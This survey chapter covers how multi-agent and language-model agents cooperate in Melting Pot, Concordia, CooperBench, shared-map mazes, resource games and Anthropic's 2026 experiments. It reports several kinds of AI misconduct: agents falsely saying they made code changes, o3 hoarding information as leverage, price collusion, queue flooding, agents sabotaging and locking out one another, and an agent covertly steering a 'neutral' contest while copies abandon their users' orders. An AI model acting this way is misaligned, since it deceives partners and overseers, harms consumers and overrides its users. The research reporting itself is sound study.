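*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of how agents behave among partners they did not train with. Developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. Melting Pot then places the agents, without further training, in the same game with a background population they have never met. The paper gives the example of a carmaker that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

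Resident mode puts the tested agents in the majority and checks whether a few newcomers can disrupt them. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must adapt to the others' habits. A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of a single agent. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, an agent that leaves the cleaning to others might do well as a visitor, but a group of its copies would soon have no apples.

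The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background population. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

This may be because agents trained on the group's reward learned with partners that shared their goal. In the apple-harvesting game, for example, an agent benefits from restraint only if the others also show it. Piche and colleagues' team-trained language models had a similar weakness against a selfish partner.

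Selfish agents often miss much of what they could gain by cooperating with each other, so selfish training is not a good solution. Training against a mix of opponents can teach agents to reciprocate. But even two agents willing to cooperate may clash if they have different standards of fairness.

A low score with unfamiliar partners can also mean that the agents never learned the game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes the original Overcooked kitchens and adds larger ones for six and nine players. Agents scored very low in these cooking games, which the paper attributes to training them without the extra rewards that most Overcooked researchers use to help agents discover the recipes.

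### The contests

Two contests turned these tests into competitions. In the Melting Pot contest, entrants submitted trained agents, and the organisers converted each average reward to a common scale:

(score − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a result above 1 meant an entry beat the best reference agent, and a result below 0 meant it did worse than all of them. The paper argues for looking past this single number, and uses the results to build a profile of each entry's cooperative abilities.

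The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings: friends choosing a pub, traders haggling, a labour dispute, the founding of a state, and a reality show. Entrants wrote code around a language model that they did not supply themselves, so a bigger budget could not buy a stronger model. The code could store memories, do calculations or decide what the model saw.

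The organisers wrote background characters that were naively generous, stubborn, or willing to cooperate only if others did. Entrants practised on public scenarios, then faced new ones with unfamiliar characters. The five best entries went on to a final round of cross-play, which decided the winner.

Some agents did moderately well at negotiating but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm, skills an agent needs when cooperation is possible but its partners are not yet cooperating. The entrants knew that every scenario would offer some gain from cooperation, so the contest could not test whether an agent would recognise a situation where cooperation offered no gain.

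### Which score to use

For a team, the choice of partners can change which agent looks best, as it did in Hanabi. For self-interested agents, the ranking also depends on whose payoff is counted. Suppose three agents each play the prisoner's dilemma above for many rounds with each stranger they meet. Half of the strangers always cooperate, and the other half always defect. The table shows average payoffs per round.

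| Agent | Own payoff with a copy of itself | Own payoff with strangers | Pair's total with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat score the same in self-play. With strangers, the defector earns the most of the three agents, but the pairs it joins have the lowest combined payoff. The ranking also depends on which strangers the agents meet. If the strangers all played tit-for-tat, the defector would average 1 and the other two agents 2, so the defector would rank last on every measure.

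An agent's owner will usually care most about the agent's payoff, but that payoff doesn't show what happens to everyone else. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how the background population fares, to indicate how an agent might affect people. In the table, an owner who replaces tit-for-tat with the defector gains 0.5 per round, and the strangers lose 1.

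## How do language-model agents behave with shared goals and with separate ones?

Most of the agents described so far learned their behaviour from a reward in the game itself, often over millions of steps. A language-model agent usually gets a written instruction instead, such as to maximise the team's revenue or its own profit, and acts on it using what it learned from other tasks.

Language-model agents receive their goal as an instruction, not as a reward function. No score changes their behaviour during the task, and they may pursue the stated goal only in part. Agents that receive the same goal still count as a team, but experiments with them measure a model's dispositions as well as its skill. A team of trained agents fails because of how they learned, but instructed agents may also fail because they were acting on something other than the instruction.

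### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must each add a new feature to the same program. The researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the two features are compatible. But in 77 per cent of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have to coordinate.

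Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. The two can send each other messages at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. If the changes can't be combined, both agents fail.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of late 2025, succeeded in about 25 per cent of the tasks. A single agent that had to write both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

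The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs did about as well without messaging. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the pair's changes conflicted 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents could agree on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

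The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42 per cent to wrong expectations, meaning that an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing. For example, one agent announced where it would insert a piece of code, and the other carried on as if that code would not exist. Another 32 per cent were broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later said it had, but the merged program did not contain the check. The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures, such as a direct question that got no answer.

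The bargaining agents that Yao and colleagues studied also abandoned agreements, but some of them could gain by doing so, whereas neither agent in CooperBench benefits from a broken promise. Khatua and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from training, because models learn to distrust claims they cannot check. That distrust is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but an agent that cannot see its partner's copy of the program has to rely on such claims.

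### What a team leader adds

In May 2026, CooperBench published a rerun that compared ways of organising the work. It has no named authors, but the transcripts are in the project's public data collection. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, on a model deployment labelled GPT-5.5.

| Setting | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
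| Pair without assigned roles | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Team with a lead | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The plain pairs did much better than the pairs in the original study. This may be because the model was newer, or because the agents could now fetch each other's changes through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The differences in the table are modest. Assuming the runs are independent, each comparison with the single agent has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The team's advantage is slightly larger than that margin, and the plain pairs' disadvantage is slightly smaller.

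In the team setting, one agent was the lead, and the two agents shared a task list and notes. When the other agent finished its feature, the lead combined the two features, ran the tests again and submitted a single program. This took about two extra minutes, so the team was slower than one agent working alone.

The plain pairs had no lead, so neither agent was responsible for the combined program. In 32 per cent of them, the two agents submitted identical code after copying each other's changes until only one of the two features was left.

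The project also removed parts of the team's setup one at a time on a set of 50 tasks. The team passed 31 of 50 with the full setup, 20 of 48 without the shared task list, and 15 of 46 without the shared notes. It did no worse without the formal protocol, passing 35 of 50. Under the protocol, the lead had spent some of its time reminding the other agent to mark items on the list as done.

### Half a map each

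Programming tasks make teamwork hard to test because an agent can fail at the programming itself. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used a task that most models could at least partly do alone. Two agents must find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each gets a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents can talk in any way they like, but they must agree on each move.

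If the shortest route has length a, and the agents' last valid position is b steps from the goal, they score

(a − b)/a

A pair that gets within 2 steps of the goal on a route of 8 therefore scores 0.75.

Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. Splitting the map does not fully explain the loss, because many models did well when a single agent received both half-maps, which together contain the same information as the whole map.

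In one failed attempt at the maze, two copies of Grok-3 didn't notice that one was writing the row first while the other was reading the column first. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) look the same in either order, so neither agent had any sign of the mismatch. Models from different companies had a similar problem in the cat-and-dog game, where they disagreed about what a light meant, but the agents in the maze could have settled their disagreement in one sentence.

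Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 on average, and two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. When the two models worked together, the score depended heavily on which spoke first. They scored 0.77 if o3 did and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In the dialogues that Davidson and colleagues examined, o3 opened by listing every cell of its map along with its coordinate system. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style and planned only a move or two ahead.

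The researchers then let o3 send only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took its place, and this raised the score substantially. The message gave the weaker agents a common way to describe the maze, which they could use but had not set up themselves. It could not have told them the route, because o3 had seen only half of the map. o3 helped less when it joined later, after two weak models had spent several turns misunderstanding each other.

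### Withholding help that costs nothing

The agents in the maze tried to help each other but often couldn't work out how. In another experiment, some agents apparently chose not to help. For *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue and cooperate with one another.

The agents start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. An agent keeps a copy of whatever it sends. The revenue from a task goes to the agent that submits it.

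The best policy is to ask for everything one needs, send everything others ask for, and submit at once. An agent can then ask in one round and submit in the next, so it completes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents complete about

10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200

tasks. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204, because the pieces gradually spread and the agents had less to ask for.

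Sending a piece leaves the sender's revenue unchanged and raises someone else's. In the earlier formula Uᵢ = Rᵢ + w·Rⱼ, sending is therefore the better choice for any weight w above zero, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma w had to exceed 1/2. Even an agent that ignores its instruction and cares only about its own revenue loses nothing directly by sending.

Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided only what to send and when to submit. In the other, software answered every request truthfully. The table shows the percentage of the 204 tasks that were completed.

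| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly in every version, so the task was probably too hard for it. o3 did very well once it no longer had to send anything, which shows that it could ask for the right pieces and submit its work. When it only had to answer requests and submit, its score stayed at 15 per cent.

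The private notes that the agents wrote before acting support the view that o3 was withholding on purpose. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained plans to hold pieces back or use them as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". The instructions contained nothing about bargaining, but o3 treated a team's problem as a negotiation between agents with separate goals.

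The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld information is less convincing. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary version, and its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent only when software multiplied the number of requests. An agent that deliberately withheld information would not have answered so many, so the volume of requests may have caused the fall.

Yadav and colleagues also tried paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece. This nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best policy in three steps roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83 per cent. Hiding other agents' revenue and some shared records helped most of the weaker teams but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent, perhaps because its agents had used this information to follow the group's progress.

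The study found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its score, though eight models are too few to rule one out. It also found that the same model's cooperativeness varied with the task. o3 was among the best partners in the maze, where neither agent could move without the other's consent.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

In autumn 2026, much larger teams of agents succeeded at much harder work. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

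The first attempts failed much like those in CooperBench. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia researchers helped design. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent can split a statement into parts, and other agents can look up which parts are ready to work on. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, so many agents can work without editing the same text.

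Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. These checks caught several false statements early. Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of them, but an agent could have wasted days looking for one.

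*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. One agent was the lead, instructed to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. The team took 28.7 hours and produced about a third as much text as the first team.

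Anthropic gave the second team the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it to prove, along with 47 smaller results from the first proof. The agents also ran on a newer model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the size of the team.

A team at the company Axiom Math used a similar approach on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 journal pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the result runs to 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents started from a blueprint based on the published proof.

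Formal mathematics suits teams of agents because it is easy to divide into separate parts. An agent that uses another agent's theorem needs to know exactly what the theorem states, but not how its proof works. Two programmers who add features to the same function have no such boundary, and each can break the other's code without editing the same line.

Automatic checking also means that agents don't have to trust each other's reports. In CooperBench, an agent could report that it had added a check when it had not, and its partner had no way to find out. Lean automatically accepts or rejects each proof, which exposes a false report before other agents can build on it.

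Martin describes no run with 1,000 equal agents, so it is harder to say how much the hierarchy contributed. The early attempts failed, which suggests that a large team needs a shared record of finished and remaining work. The second run shows that an ordinary database can serve as that record, at least when the agents begin with a good list of milestones.

### Working together without a checker

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments in which versions of Claude worked on some tasks that divide cleanly and others that do not.

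Searching for security flaws is a task that divides cleanly, because each flaw stands on its own and one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. In one study, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview with the forum found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents that worked separately found 21 while producing 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they found flaws at similar rates.

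Anthropic also asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game within 12 hours. The parts of a game depend on each other, and no automatic test can establish whether it is fun. To change the shared program, an agent had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that must then be merged. Researchers measured how many of these requests were merged and how much the agents worked on the same code. If an agent worked on only one file and wrote 90 of its 100 lines, its code-sharing score was 0.1.

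Groups of 80 agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models tested, both shared code and merged most of their changes.

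None of Anthropic's groups of agents produced a good game. The games ran too fast for people to follow and had confusing controls. Anthropic assigned roles such as programmer or play tester in some groups and named one agent chief executive in others, but neither made much difference. The lead in the CooperBench rerun probably helped because it had the specific job of combining the code and running the tests. Giving an agent authority over the others adds little if it cannot tell whether their work is good.

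### Pooling what each agent knows

Anthropic also tested whether agents with a common goal share the right facts. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent therefore leans towards the first candidate at the start, even though together they know four points for the second and only two for the first.

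In Anthropic's tasks of this kind, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models chose it 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. The agents could have solved the problem by each listing what it knew, but they tended to settle on the choice that the shared facts supported, as human groups often do.

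Agents also fail when they believe others too readily. In another test, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could find this out only by noticing that the reports contradicted each other. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

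Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. An agent that discounted any report at odds with the majority would be harder to deceive, but it would also dismiss the one colleague who had the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that people rely on institutions to handle this conflict. Courts, for example, discount witnesses who have something to gain but still hear a single witness against many.

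### Sharing a resource

When agents have separate goals, they may work out what would be best for the group and still not do it. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource. In the fishing version, five agents each decide how much to catch every month. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The agents can catch a total of 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. But an agent that takes more keeps all of the extra catch, while all five share the resulting loss.

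Most of the models available at the time used up the resource, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. In their review of earlier work, Yadav and colleagues note that explicitly prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way made their behaviour more sustainable.

In 2025, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in a range of economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish those who did not cooperate. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less. Piedrahita and colleagues reported in the same year that reasoning models were more likely to free-ride in public goods games, taking a share of the benefits without contributing.

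One would expect this if the models worked through the payoffs, since an agent earns more in a single round by not contributing. The reasoning models in CoopEval also nearly always defected until the researchers changed the rules to reward cooperation. Withholding free help is different, because a reasoning model acted competitively there even though it had been told to help the group.

In a newer case of overuse, from Anthropic's 2026 experiments, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place in the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

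The agents' similarity made this worse, because copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents began work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Making the same choice would be useful in the game with ten levers, where two players have to match, but it is harmful when agents need to spread out, as in the bar problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

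### Agreeing on prices

Self-interested language models can also cooperate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price. In the standard model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

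Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices is weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers in a competitive market also end up charging the same price. Colluding sellers would keep that price further above cost, but Anthropic gives no figures for the gap.

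The Q-learning pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied kept prices high only after long training by trial and error. These language-model agents had no training in the game and no experience of each other, but they could propose high prices in their first message, presumably because they had learned from their training text that sellers do better without a price war.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

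In Anthropic's last experiment, three copies of the same model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Cooperation was hard because the agents could not all carry out their instructions. At first, none of them knew about the others, and each could undo the others' work.

If each agent would rather have the program finished in another language than left unfinished, the situation resembles a three-player battle of the sexes. But the agents did not know they were in such a game, and each saw only that its work kept disappearing.

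All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work more and more aggressively, and tried to protect and disguise their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up.

Some groups worked out that their opponents were following different orders. They then agreed to stop, and often apologised and cleaned up the damage. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model, and 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or did not end within the four hours.

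Mythos 5 had a high share of truces, but in some trials one of its copies first locked the others out, then restored their access before they came to terms. Anthropic concludes that greater ability does not by itself make a model more cooperative, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner.

In several trials, the copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust proposed a test that looked neutral but that it expected Rust to win, and noted privately that it should not appear to be choosing the measure to suit itself. The other two lost and gave up the program. They kept their agreement with the other agents but dropped the instructions of their own users, who had not agreed to any contest. In many of the other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.
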